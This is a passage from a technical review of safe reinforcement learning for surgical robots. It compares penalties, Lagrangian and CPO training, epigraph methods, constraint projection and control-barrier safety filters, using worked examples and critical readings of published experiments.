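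With a penalty, a policy learns to break the limit wherever the extra reward exceeds the penalty. On a flap that adheres more firmly, the quick pull might earn 0.9 more than the careful one, and β = 0.7 would no longer prevent it. Raising β to 5 would, but early in training, when the policy handles tissue clumsily, almost every contact would then bring a large loss, and the policy may learn to leave the flap alone. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for teams of robots, where small penalties lead to violations and large ones to poor performance on the task. The engineer also can't predict the number of breaches from β, and has to train a policy, count them, and start again with another value.

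### A cost budget and a multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the reward and the cost apart and gives the cost a budget d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward of policy π, and J_C is its expected total cost, E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]. The engineer sets a limit on J_C instead of choosing a penalty weight for cost.

The usual way to solve this problem is to combine both parts in one expression with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which cannot be negative:

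L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training then looks for the policy with the largest L, on the assumption that λ always takes the value that makes L smallest:

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

This is equivalent to the original problem. If a policy violates the constraint, J_C − d is positive, so increasing λ lowers L without limit and the policy cannot be optimal. If a policy satisfies the constraint, the minimum of L over λ is J_R, reached at λ = 0 (or at any λ when J_C = d). The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

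In practice the algorithm alternates between two updates. It first holds λ still and improves the policy on the reward r_t − λc_t, which is the penalty method with λ in place of β. Then it moves λ a small step in the direction that lowers L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a step of size η gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The maximum with 0 prevents a negative λ, which would reward breaches.

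Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.5, the step size η is 0.1, the cost budget is 1, and the latest batch of episodes has an average cost of 4. The new λ is 0.5 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.8. The quick pull, which scored 0.1 higher than the careful one under the old λ, now scores 0.2 lower. If the average cost then drops to 0.5, λ falls to 0.75. Researchers have used this method to train a policy for robotic colonoscopy.

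The Lagrange multiplier λ increases only after the policy has exceeded a constraint limit. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues describe the method as a remedy applied after violations and propose a penalty that acts beforehand. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) had already reported that policies often violate constraints during Lagrangian training, because the current λ may be too low to keep them safe. This objection is weak for most surgical policies because they are trained in simulators, where violations injure nobody. It becomes serious when training continues on a physical robot.

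### When the budget approaches zero

The natural budget for an injury such as perforation is zero, but the multiplier λ works poorly with this budget. Costs cannot be negative, so when d = 0, J_C − d is never below zero and λ can never decrease.

A small positive budget barely helps. With d = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a batch with no breaches lowers λ by 0.001, while a batch with an average cost of 0.51 raises it by 0.05, so it takes 50 clean batches to undo one bad one. RL policies act partly at random during training to discover better movements, so bad batches recur and λ keeps rising.

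A large λ makes learning erratic. Each update moves the network's parameters along a gradient, the direction that most improves the objective, and the cost's contribution to that gradient is proportional to λ. At λ = 500, one unlucky episode contributes a thousand times as much as at λ = 0.5. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) discusses dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep the gradients moderate, but at λ = 99 the task reward then has only 1% of its original weight. With so little weight on the task, a retraction policy can bring its cost to zero by never touching the flap.

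### What an average permits

Engineers can avoid this instability by accepting a budget above zero, but J_C is an average over episodes. Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps, each step over the force limit has a cost of 1, and costs are not discounted. Policy A exceeds the limit for one step in each of 100 episodes. Policy B stays within the limit for 99 episodes and exceeds it for all 100 steps of the last. Both have a mean cost of 1, so both meet a budget of 1, and the multiplier update is the same for both.

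The two policies affect patients very differently. At 20 steps per second, policy B presses too hard for five seconds without a break, which is long enough to risk crushing tissue. Policy A presses too hard for at most a twentieth of a second at a time. But if the danger is perforation, A may be the worse policy, because it exposes all 100 patients to a moment of excessive force, while B exposes only one patient to excessive force.

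Other summaries of the same costs separate the two policies, though not always in the useful direction:

| Summary of the cost | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Highest mean at any one step, if A's breach always comes at the grasp | 1 | 0.01 |
| Level that 95% of episodes do not exceed | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Share of episodes with any breach | 100% | 1% |

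*SonoGym* (2025), a simulator for surgical tasks guided by robotic ultrasound, limits the expected cost at every step. This is stricter than a limit on the whole episode, but it still averages over episodes. With a limit of 0.05 per step, A would fail and B would pass. *ROSCOM* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses value at risk, the level that a chosen share of outcomes does not exceed. At 95%, this measure is 0 for B because the disastrous episode falls in the excluded 5%. The mean of the worst 5%, known as conditional value at risk, does include that episode. An engineer worried about rare, prolonged overload would do better to limit this mean, while one worried about perforation should limit the share of episodes with any breach.

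Sampling makes rare overload even harder to control. If an algorithm estimates cost from batches of five episodes, about 95% of policy B's batches will contain no breach (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). The algorithm would need about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach.

### Constrained policy optimisation, and a robot that scans the spine

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, does without a multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. It estimates how a small change in the network's parameters, Δθ, would alter the reward and the cost, and then solves a small problem at every update:

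maximise g·Δθ subject to J_C + b·Δθ ≤ d, with Δθ small

Here g and b are the gradients of the reward and the cost. If the current policy has a cost of 0.9 and the budget is 1, CPO allows only changes predicted to add at most 0.1. The limit on the size of Δθ keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the predictions are most reliable. Every policy during training should therefore stay near the budget, which suits training on a physical robot. But the predictions are linear approximations based on a limited number of episodes, so a policy can still exceed the budget, and the budget limits only the average cost.

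Duan and colleagues used a related method in their ultrasound experiment, where a robot arm pressed a probe against a model of a human back with a curved spine. The policy received an ultrasound image and chose a contact force. It was trained to minimise 1 − P, where P is an image-recognition network's confidence in its detection of the spinous process, the bony ridge at the back of a vertebra. They trained at six places, three in the lower back and three higher up, starting from a force of 0.5 N. Each update used five trials, with at most 100 updates per place. A constraint with a limit of 10 N restricted the updates. A logarithmic barrier enforced this constraint by adding a term that grows without bound as the predicted margin approaches zero.

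The policy trained with ordinary RL exceeded the 10 N limit in some cases, which is unsurprising because the network's confidence rose with force and nothing in the objective discouraged pressing harder. The constrained policy stayed below the limit and produced final images of the spine of comparable quality.

The experiment by Duan and colleagues is weak evidence of safety. They plot force against training iterations but do not count violations, and they tested on only one model of a back. Their constraint applies to an expected total, while the safety claim concerns the force at each moment. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each update improves the image objective, but not that the force stays below 10 N.

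The task was also unusually easy to constrain because the policy's action was a force command. The engineers could have capped that command at 10 N and used ordinary RL. A retraction policy commands movements instead, and the force depends on how the tissue responds, so no simple cap on the command would limit the force. Constrained training is therefore more useful for retraction.

### A penalty against constrained training

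A well-tuned penalty can match the constrained methods, at least on a fixed task. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick a small object off a person's open palm. Their force limit of 50 N, which they took as the threshold of discomfort, is far too high for an internal organ, but the task, like retraction, requires the robot to touch the body.

Their reward gives 500 points for reaching the object and adds a term for the force F on the hand. They write this term as separate formulas for forces below and above 50 N, but both simplify to 50 − F. In the final version the force term has a weight of 2, so a contact at 10 N earns 500 + 2 × 40 = 580 points and one at 60 N earns 500 − 2 × 10 = 480. Crossing 50 N has no special consequence, and reaching the hand with too much force still earns far more than failing to reach it.

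Even so, the tuned reward worked well in simulation. Force exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes without a force term and in 13% with one. The rate fell to 0.2% after Mulkana and colleagues doubled the term's weight and added terms for smooth movement and for smaller steps near the hand. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from changing how the robot approached the hand rather than from penalizing force.

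They then compared the result with CPO and with a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, the RL algorithm they had used themselves. Each method ran for 1,000 simulated episodes with the hand in random positions:

| Result | ContactRL (penalty) | CPO | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 87.17% | 33.33% | 55.60% |
| Mean force on the hand, ± standard deviation | 9.90 ± 14.70 N | 6.09 ± 44.02 N | 14.77 ± 29.55 N |
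| Number of violations | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Reported violation rate | 0.20% | 2.41% | 0.20% |
| Mean time to complete | 0.50 s | 0.35 s | 1.08 s |

The penalty and the Lagrangian method had one violation each, but the penalty was better at completing the task. CPO had the lowest mean force but the most violations. The standard deviation of its force was seven times the mean, so most contacts must have been gentle and a few very hard, which is a measured example of the averaging problem.

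The violation rates do not match the counts, because one violation in 1,000 episodes is 0.1% and seven are 0.7%. Mulkana and colleagues do not explain the difference. They tried five weightings of their own reward but do not describe similar tuning of the two constrained methods or report the cost budgets. A budget set too tight could by itself account for the low success rates. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that penalties are better than constraints, although it is good evidence that a tuned penalty can work.

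The group then ran 360 handovers with 12 people, and the force stayed below 10 N. A run-time filter limited the arm's kinetic energy in those trials, so they do not show how the trained policy would have behaved without it.

### The epigraph form

The epigraph form handles a budget of zero without a multiplier. In mathematics, the epigraph of a function is the region on or above its graph. Let J now be a quantity to minimise, such as the time a retraction takes, and let h be the worst breach in the episode:

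h = max over t of (F_t − F_max)

A negative h means that the force stayed below the limit throughout. The original problem is to minimise J subject to h ≤ 0. The epigraph form adds a number z as a ceiling on J, and then lowers the ceiling as far as it will go:

minimise z subject to h ≤ 0 and J ≤ z

Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of h and J − z is at most 0, so they merge into one:

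minimise z subject to [ min over π of max{h(π), J(π) − z} ] ≤ 0

Training solves the inner problem, which is to find the policy with the smallest maximum for a given z. This problem has no separate constraint. The outer problem is a one-dimensional search for the smallest workable z.

Take three retraction policies and a force limit of 1 N. The last three columns give max{h, J − z} for different ceilings:

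| Policy | h (N) | J (s) | z = 5 | z = 7 | z = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | −0.1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Slow | −0.6 | 15 | 10 | 8 | −0.6 |

With z = 5, the smallest entry is positive (0.3), so no policy is both safe and finished within five seconds. At z = 7 the moderate policy reaches 0, and no smaller z works, so z = 7 is the solution. At z = 20 there is time to spare, and the slow policy, the gentlest of the three, has the smallest entry. This is why So and Fan describe z as a budget for the task cost. The table compares newtons with seconds, so in a real system the engineer must first scale the two quantities sensibly.

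The epigraph form stays stable because z is subtracted, not multiplied, so a large z changes which term is larger but does not magnify the gradient. Because h records the worst moment, a policy cannot make up for a dangerous spike with a long gentle stretch. So and Fan tested their algorithm on problems up to a simulated F-16 with 17 state variables. It matched or exceeded the safety of existing methods and was ten times better at bringing systems to a stable goal. Zhang, So and colleagues extended it to groups of robots. With the same settings on eight simulated tasks, it was as safe as the most cautious alternatives and performed as well as the most aggressive. Their small drones also completed every hardware trial safely, but neither set of tests included soft objects.

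Soft tissue brings back part of the averaging problem. The mathematics in both papers assumes that the present state and action determine the next state. This assumption fails when the robot cannot see where a flap is attached, and a network trained on many such flaps learns the expected worst breach given what the robot can observe. If 99 flaps that look alike peak at 0.1 N below the limit and one peaks at 5 N above it, the average of h is (99 × −0.1 + 5)/100, or about −0.05, so the algorithm would treat the manoeuvre as safe.

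### Epigraph training with a human operator

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* compares epigraph training to training with penalties. In haptic shared control, a person and a robot push the same instrument at once, and the person feels forces through the hand control. In the simulated experiments, the instrument had to follow a straight path, go around a rigid obstacle and rejoin the path. The experiments model navigation before contact, in which touching anything counts as a failure, so the constraint is a no-go zone and does not limit the force on tissue.

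Two established RL algorithms, MADDPG and rMAPPO, received penalties for entering or approaching the obstacle. The epigraph version used a signed clearance that turned positive within 0.5 mm of the surface. For each method the researchers trained one robot policy with a simulated partner that followed a fixed spring-like rule, and another with a partner that learned at the same time. Two real operators then took the partner's place and steered around a sphere, five times with each of the six policies, which makes 60 episodes:

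| Method | Partner in training | Goal reached | Steps in collision | Steps within 7.5 mm of the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG (penalty) | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 1.94% | 3.69% |
| rMAPPO (penalty) | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 2.06% | 4.14% |
| Epigraph | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.18% |
| MADDPG (penalty) | Learned | 9 of 10 | 0% | 1.10% |
| rMAPPO (penalty) | Learned | 7 of 10 | 0.38% | 3.66% |
| Epigraph | Learned | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.97% |

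The penalty policies trained with a fixed partner succeeded in every episode, even though the instrument was inside the obstacle on about 2% of steps. Collisions did not end an episode, so success meant only that the instrument reached its goal. Only the epigraph policies succeeded in every episode without collisions.

Results were similar in simulated tests without an operator. Policies trained with a sphere as the obstacle were then tested with a cube. The instrument collided on 1.1% of steps under rMAPPO and on none under the epigraph policy. MADDPG also avoided collisions, but it covered only 60% of the route. With a perforated cone-shaped shell as the obstacle, rMAPPO collided on 1.75% of steps and the epigraph policy again on none, although no method finished within the required 10 mm of the goal.

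The drawback of the epigraph policies was their wide detours. Around the shell, the instrument typically deviated from the planned path by 25.8 mm, compared with 7.9 mm for rMAPPO. A surgeon working between organs rarely has that much room, and a detour past one structure may lead into another that no constraint covers. The instrument also followed the operators' hands less closely. With fixed-partner training, the typical gap between the position the hand indicated and the simulated tip was 57 mm for the epigraph policy and 17 mm for rMAPPO.

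Two operators are too few to support a general ranking, and the same two had supplied the movements used to calibrate the hand control. The epigraph policy also learned from a different reward, without the penalty terms, so the experiment compares complete training procedures and does not isolate the effect of the epigraph form. The results suggest that epigraph training can keep an instrument out of a mapped region, but they provide no evidence about limiting how hard the instrument pulls on tissue after grasping it.

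### Projecting actions onto the constraint surface

Penalties, multipliers and the epigraph form all let a policy try a dangerous action and learn from the result. Projection changes the action first. Picture the boundary of a no-go zone as a surface, with the instrument's tip on it. Any movement a has a part that crosses the surface and a part that runs along it, in what mathematicians call the tangent space. If n is a vector of length 1 that points into the forbidden zone, and a has a component in that direction, the projected movement is

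a′ = a − (n·a)n

A command to move 3 mm along the liver and 4 mm into it becomes a movement of 3 mm along it.

On a curved boundary this is exact only for very small steps. Suppose a wire touching the inside of a vessel with a 2 mm radius moves 1 mm along the tangent, across the vessel. It would end √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 mm from the centre, or 0.24 mm into the wall. The controller therefore has to take shorter steps or steer back towards the safe side.

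Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, apply the idea throughout the safe region and not only at its edge. They write each limit as φ(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state, and add a slack variable μ ≥ 0 that measures the remaining margin:

φ(s) + μ = 0

If the instrument must stay 2 mm from an artery and is now 7 mm away, μ is 5 mm. Every safe state, paired with its slack, lies on one surface, the constraint manifold. To stay on it, the robot must move so that

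∇φ·ṡ + μ̇ = 0

where the dots denote rates of change and ∇φ is the direction in which φ rises fastest. Any clearance that the instrument gives up has to come out of the slack, and the slack can shrink only more and more slowly as it nears zero. The policy chooses among movements in the tangent space of this surface, so even a random choice during training is safe under the method's assumptions.

This is the only one of the four approaches designed to respect the limit from the first episode. It works with any RL algorithm and needs no backup policy, but it does need a known, smooth formula for every limit and a model of how each command changes the state. Liu and colleagues used it to continue training a physical robot while it played air hockey, a fast game with frequent contact. If disturbances are bounded, the violations are bounded too, though not necessarily zero.

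These conditions hold much better on an air hockey table than in an abdomen. To enforce a no-go zone, the robot needs an up-to-date map. For a force limit, ∇φ depends on the tissue's stiffness, so if the tissue is stiffer than the value used in the controller, the projected action can satisfy the equation and still exceed the limit.

*Making RL safer by first learning what is a safe situation*, a post that reproduces the abstract of a July 2024 paper by Fan, Chen and colleagues, describes safe experience reshaping, a method developed for surgical robots such as the da Vinci. The method learns the geometry of the constraints from data instead of requiring a formula. It then projects each unsafe action onto the tangent space of the learned constraint surface and trains the policy on the resulting safe experience. Fan and colleagues tested it on three tasks that resemble surgery, including cutting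 in two dimensions and debridement, the removal of damaged tissue, in three. It broke the constraints less often, succeeded more often and learned faster than five other methods, among them penalties and Lagrangian-type training. The abstract gives no figures for these differences.

The method still violated constraints, so projection onto a learned surface lacks the guarantee that a correct formula provides. If the network places the boundary 2 mm too deep, it classifies actions within that 2 mm as safe, and the policy trains on them. Fan later handled moving boundaries differently, using a camera module to locate the structures to avoid and software to build barriers around them. Fan used this approach in a task based on lymph node removal and transferred the trained policy to a physical robot.

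Geometric projection also doesn't limit sideways loads. A movement parallel to the organ's surface keeps the same clearance, so the projection leaves it unchanged, even if the movement tears the flap in the gripper.

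## Correcting unsafe actions during the operation

Constrained training reduces the number of dangerous actions a policy proposes, but it cannot rule them out in a patient whose tissue differs from the simulator's. A safety filter is a separate program between the policy and the robot's motors. At every time step, it uses a model to predict the result of the proposed action. If the prediction satisfies the constraints, the filter passes the action on; otherwise, it sends the nearest permitted action. The filter does not depend on how the policy works, so the same filter can check a neural network's actions, a programmed path or a surgeon's hand movements.

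### Shields for a short list of actions

The simplest filter, a discrete shield, suits a robot that chooses from a short list of actions. Engineers divide the robot's possible situations into a finite number of states and work backwards from the forbidden ones. If every action in a state leads to a forbidden state, they mark that state as forbidden too. They repeat this until they find no new forbidden states. During the operation, the shield looks up the current state and removes any action that leads to a forbidden one.

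Suppose an instrument approaches an artery and at each step can speed up by 1 mm per step, keep its speed, or slow down by 1 mm per step. If it is 1 mm away and moving at 2 mm per step, it will touch the artery even if it slows down, so this state is forbidden, as contact is. If it is 3 mm away and moving at 1 mm per step, speeding up would put it in this forbidden state, so the shield removes that action two steps before the collision.

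A shield is exact if the model is correct, but its table grows quickly. Six joints with 100 positions each give 10¹² states, even without describing the tissue. Shields therefore suit a guidewire that can advance, withdraw or rotate better than a gripper that moves continuously.

### The control barrier function

A control barrier function (CBF) replaces the table with a formula. The engineer writes a function b(s) of the state s that is positive where the robot is safe, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For a no-go zone, b can be the clearance between the instrument and the zone. Checking that b is positive is not enough, because a moving instrument may be unable to stop in time. The filter therefore limits how fast b may fall:

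ḃ ≥ −γb

Here ḃ is the rate of change of b, and γ is a positive number the engineer chooses. With γ = 5 per second, a clearance of 10 mm may shrink at up to 50 mm/s, a clearance of 1 mm at up to 5 mm/s, and a clearance of zero may not shrink at all.

To see why this keeps the robot safe, multiply b by e^(γt) and differentiate:

d/dt (b·e^(γt)) = e^(γt)(ḃ + γb) ≥ 0

The product b(t)e^(γt) never decreases, so b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−γt). The right-hand side shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

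The filter also needs a model that connects the state to the action a:

ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a

The term f describes how the state changes on its own, and g describes the effect of the action. By the chain rule, the condition on b becomes a condition on a:

∇b·f(s) + ∇b·g(s)a + γb(s) ≥ 0

At any given moment everything here except a is a known number, so the inequality is linear in a. The filter then solves a quadratic program (QP), which has a squared objective and linear constraints:

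minimise ‖a − a_des‖² subject to the inequality above

where a_des is the action that the policy proposed. If the action is simply the tip's velocity, the QP reduces only the part that points at the no-go zone. With a clearance of 1 mm and γ = 5, a command to move at 12 mm/s towards the liver and 4 mm/s along it becomes 5 mm/s towards it and 4 mm/s along it.

The method needs an extra step when the action a is a motor torque or an air pressure. These change the robot's acceleration, so ḃ does not contain a, and the QP cannot change ḃ by adjusting a. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a recurring difficulty with contact forces and friction. A high-order CBF addresses it by defining a second function, b₁ = ḃ + γ₁b, and applying the same kind of condition to it, ḃ₁ ≥ −γ₂b₁.

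### A force limit as a barrier

For a tool at depth x in tissue of stiffness k, the spring relation F = kx gives the barrier

b = F_max − kx

Its rate of change is ḃ = −kẋ, and putting this into the CBF condition gives a speed limit:

ẋ ≤ γ(F_max/k − x)

With F_max = 1 N and k = 200 N/m, the depth limit is again 5 mm. At x = 4 mm and γ = 5 per second, the tool may advance at up to 5 × (5 − 4) = 5 mm/s. At 4.8 mm, the speed limit falls to 1 mm/s.

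Suppose the true stiffness is 500 N/m. At 4 mm the tool presses with 2 N, twice the limit, but the filter calculates 0.8 N and still permits 5 mm/s. The tool can continue towards 5 mm, where the force is 2.5 N. A filter with the correct stiffness would make it withdraw at 10 mm/s. The proof still holds for the b in the program, which no longer describes the tissue.

A 50 ms delay between reading and movement adds more error. At 5 mm/s, the tool advances another 0.25 mm before the filter can respond to its position at 4 mm. This adds 0.05 N in the softer tissue and 0.125 N in the stiffer one, for totals of 0.85 N and 2.125 N. With the correct stiffness and γ = 5, the delay alone does not take the force past 1 N, because the permitted speed falls as the tool goes deeper. With γ = 30, the filter would permit 30 mm/s at 4 mm, so the tool would travel 1.5 mm during the delay and the force would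 reach 1.1 N even with the correct stiffness.

A force sensor makes the stiffness error much less serious. If the filter uses b = F_max − F, where F is the measured force, a wrong k changes how fast the tool approaches the limit but not where the limit lies. In the stiff tissue, the force rises 2.5 times as fast as the filter predicts. With the same 50 ms delay, and starting from rest at 0.8 N, the force would peak at about 1.03 N instead of 2.5 N. A prompt force reading therefore helps a force-limiting filter more than a better stiffness estimate does.

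That reading is hard to obtain when the tissue forces are small. *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (2026) describes a simulator for testing policies in keyhole surgery. At the tool mount, the instrument's weight of 4.7 N masks contact forces of tens of millinewtons. One version of the simulator therefore subtracts the weight, using a model fitted to 54 stationary poses. A 1% error in the weight would be 0.047 N, as large as the contact force. Once the jaws have grasped tissue, the force channel records the force that the software uses to hold the tissue in place instead of the tissue's reaction, so a retraction filter tested on that channel would limit the wrong force.

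### Force filters on deformable surfaces

The closest working examples of force-limiting filters from 2025 and 2026 come from soft robotics, which studies robots made from flexible materials. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used the same conversion from force to depth. The robot was an air-driven arm with two flexible segments, which pressed its tip against a thin plastic sheet attached to a force gauge. The researchers measured the sheet's stiffness beforehand and assumed they knew its exact position. The simulation used a force limit of about 0.22 N and a stiffness of about 11 N/m, which correspond to a depth of 2 cm.

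The arm followed a fixed rhythm of pressures that would have pushed it past the limit. The filter adjusted these pressures with one of three settings, from cautious to permissive:

| Filter setting | Peak force in simulation, % of limit | Peak force on hardware, % of limit |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 121 |
| Permissive | 95 | 91 |
| Medium | 58 | 83 |
| Cautious | 0 | Under 1 |

The filter kept the force below the limit on hardware with all three settings, but the simulation predicted the remaining margin poorly. With the medium setting, the simulated arm used 58% of the permitted force and the real arm used 83%. The model left out the force of the sheet pushing back on the arm, which Dickson and colleagues say is realistic only for light contact. Much more permissive settings exceeded the limit both in simulation and on hardware, mainly, they think, because the arm left the safe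 region between two calculations. In some tests, another part of the arm also touched the sheet, but the filter covered only the tip.

Other work includes the speed of contact in the force model. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025) models contact with a spring and a damper, so a fast approach brings the force closer to its limit than a slow one does. It cites ISO/TS 15066 as a possible source of force limits, but that document sets thresholds for each part of the body for people who work beside industrial robots, so it doesn't cover internal injuries such as a perforated bowel. In a simulation in *SoRoMoX* (2026), a filter of the same type kept a soft robot's contact force at or below 5 N, compared with a peak of 33.5 N without it. However, the robot finished 32 mm from its target with the filter, compared with 3 mm without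 it. In surgery, a retraction that ends 3 cm short may not expose the tissue it was meant to.

Work on tissue itself has used a weaker kind of limit, a soft constraint like the reward penalties in training. In *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a controller that lifts a flap until the camera can see beneath it, and tested it on tissue outside the body. A neural network trained in simulation estimates the largest force at the grasp, and the controller adds a penalty to its objective based on how that estimate compares with a safe value. The simulator supplies only relative forces, so the safe value is not a tested limit in newtons.

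### Vector-field constraints for teleoperated surgery

Surgical engineers used a similar speed limit before they applied it to learned policies. In remote-controlled surgery, an active constraint, or virtual fixture, keeps an instrument out of a forbidden region even if the surgeon steers towards it. Many early versions took effect only when the instrument reached the boundary, which could make it brake abruptly. One alternative slowed the instrument near an obstacle, even when it was moving harmlessly alongside the obstacle.

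Marinho, Adorno and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities*, solved both problems for operations through the nose. The instruments there are 100–300 mm long and share a cone-shaped space 20–30 mm wide. The endoscope shows little beyond the tips, so the shafts can collide out of view. The method limits how quickly the distance d between any two objects may shrink:

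ḋ ≥ −η(d − d_safe)

Here d_safe is the minimum distance and η is a positive gain. This is the CBF condition with b = d − d_safe and γ = η. The rate ḋ depends on the movement of both objects. If the rule permits the gap to close at 5 mm/s and a second instrument is approaching at 3 mm/s, the first may advance at only 2 mm/s. The inequality can be applied to points and lines along the whole instrument, and it does not restrict sideways movement.

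Marinho and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot inside a 3D-printed model of a head, where it prevented the instruments from colliding with each other or the model. They also used it while an operator cut a flexible membrane by remote control. The membrane test shows that the constraints can operate while an instrument deforms something, but they limited distances and not the load on the membrane.

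In later work on CBFs, Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation* that the constraints in virtual fixtures are typically discontinuous and lack formal guarantees. The first criticism fits the older methods well but not the 2018 method, which slows the instrument smoothly. Research on virtual fixtures and research on CBFs are now converging, and *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (2026) draws on both.

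Kim and colleagues applied a CBF to the removal of early tumours from the digestive tract. The robot has to cut around each tumour so that a pathologist receives it whole, while avoiding any other tumour nearby. They placed a forbidden sphere around each tumour and tested the system only in simulation. A cable-driven endoscope is hard to model, so their filter sets a safe velocity and relies on a lower-level controller to follow it. The safety guarantee holds only if that controller corrects its errors faster than the barrier lets the instrument approach the sphere. With γ = 5 per second, the tracking error has to shrink by a factor of e in less than 0.2 seconds. Slack or friction in the cables can prevent this, even if the tumours are mapped perfectly.

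### A filter around learned surgical policies

*SSP*, the March 2026 study of the Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy framework, is the fullest test of a filter with learned surgical policies. It applied one type of filter to an RL policy that also learns from demonstrations, an imitation policy, and a programmed path follower. The simulated tasks were to reach a needle, pick one up, retrieve gauze, and move a block from one peg to another. The workspace contained a spherical or cylindrical no-go zone.

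The filter's model is a neural network that predicts how fast the instrument's position and orientation will change under a given command. The researchers trained it on 100 demonstrations of each task. To allow for its mistakes, they measured two errors. The first, E_ṡ, is the largest difference between the predicted and actual rates of change. The second, E_s, is the largest difference between the predicted and actual next states. The filter then requires

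∇b·f(y) + ∇b·g(y)a − |∇b(y)|E_ṡ + γb(y) ≥ 0 for every state y within E_s of s

The term with E_ṡ allows for the largest measured model error, acting in the most dangerous direction. The range of states y allows for error in the state itself.

Two barriers use this condition. For a spherical no-go zone with centre x_c and radius r, the spatial barrier is b = ‖x − x_c‖² − r², where x is the position of the instrument's tip. The behavioural barrier keeps the robot near the demonstrations, where the network has seen data:

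b_T = d² − ‖s − s_D‖²

Here s_D is the nearest state in any demonstration and d is the permitted distance from it, which the researchers set to 0.5.

They ran 60 simulated attempts, or rollouts, for each combination of task, zone and policy. The table gives the share with a collision, first without the filter and then with it:

| Task and no-go zone | RL policy | Imitation policy | Path follower |
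|---|---|---|---|
| Reach needle, cylinder | 50% → 0% | 58% → 12% | 92% → 17% |
| Retrieve gauze, cylinder | 72% → 0% | 75% → 18% | 98% → 0% |
| Pick up needle, cylinder | 98% → 0% | 100% → 5% | 100% → 0% |
| Move block, cylinder | 57% → 0% | 100% → 10% | 68% → 8% |
| Reach needle, sphere | 70% → 0% | 82% → 7% | 92% → 0% |
| Retrieve gauze, sphere | 50% → 0% | 83% → 2% | 100% → 0% |
| Pick up needle, sphere | 98% → 0% | 97% → 2% | 100% → 0% |
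| Move block, sphere | 58% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 47% → 0% |

The filter eliminated collisions across 480 rollouts of the RL policy, but the imitation policy still had collisions in seven of the eight conditions. The researchers also averaged the smallest value of b from each run, and they take a positive average as confirmation that the robot stayed within its boundaries. But this average was positive for the imitation policy in the gauze task with a cylinder, where 18% of runs ended in a collision.

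Avoiding the zone often meant failing the task. The filtered RL policy finished without a collision in 55–100% of rollouts, depending on the condition. The imitation policy picked up the needle in 99% of attempts without a zone. With the cylinder and the filter, it succeeded without a collision in only 12% of attempts and collided in 5%. In the remaining 83%, it avoided a collision but failed to pick up the needle. A policy trained without the zone may keep moving toward it while the filter keeps correcting the motion. Training under the constraint could help, and *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* describes such training and run-time filters as complementary.

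The researchers then moved the learned model and the RL policy to a physical dVRK without changing them. In 10 trials of picking up a needle or gauze, the unfiltered policy entered the no-go zone every time and the filtered one never did, though this is too few trials to rule out occasional collisions. They also used the path follower to drive a needle through a suture training board and to trace a cut on a model lung, where the filter steered the tool around a sphere representing a region of blood vessels.

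Among the physical experiments, only those with the gauze, the training board and the model lung plausibly involved deformable material, and the study reports no contact force for any of them. The filter models the instrument's position and orientation but not the tissue, so it could not prevent tearing outside the no-go zone.

### Does the theorem hold?

*SSP* includes a theorem that a robot that starts safe will stay safe under the filter if certain assumptions hold. If they had held in the experiments, the choice of policy would have affected how often the robot finished the task, but the robot would not have collided with any policy. The collision rate reached 18% with one policy and was zero with another, so either an assumption failed or the software did not implement the mathematics exactly.

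The weakest assumption is that the model's future error will never exceed the largest error measured so far. The proof justifies this with the behavioural barrier, which keeps the robot near the demonstrations. However, a network that is accurate at the recorded states can still be wrong between them. Its error also depends on the action, and a filter makes the robot take actions that the policy would not have chosen.

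The error in the predicted rate of change varied widely in the study. In the needle-reaching task, the largest error in each run averaged 0.0066 with the unfiltered RL policy and 1.3 with the path follower, nearly 200 times as much. When the imitation policy moved a block near a spherical zone, adding the filter raised this average from 0.0059 to 0.0657, so a margin measured without the filter would have been 11 times too small. The filter lowered the average from 0.0090 to 0.0047 for the RL policy in the gauze task with a sphere, but the proof needs an error bound that always holds.

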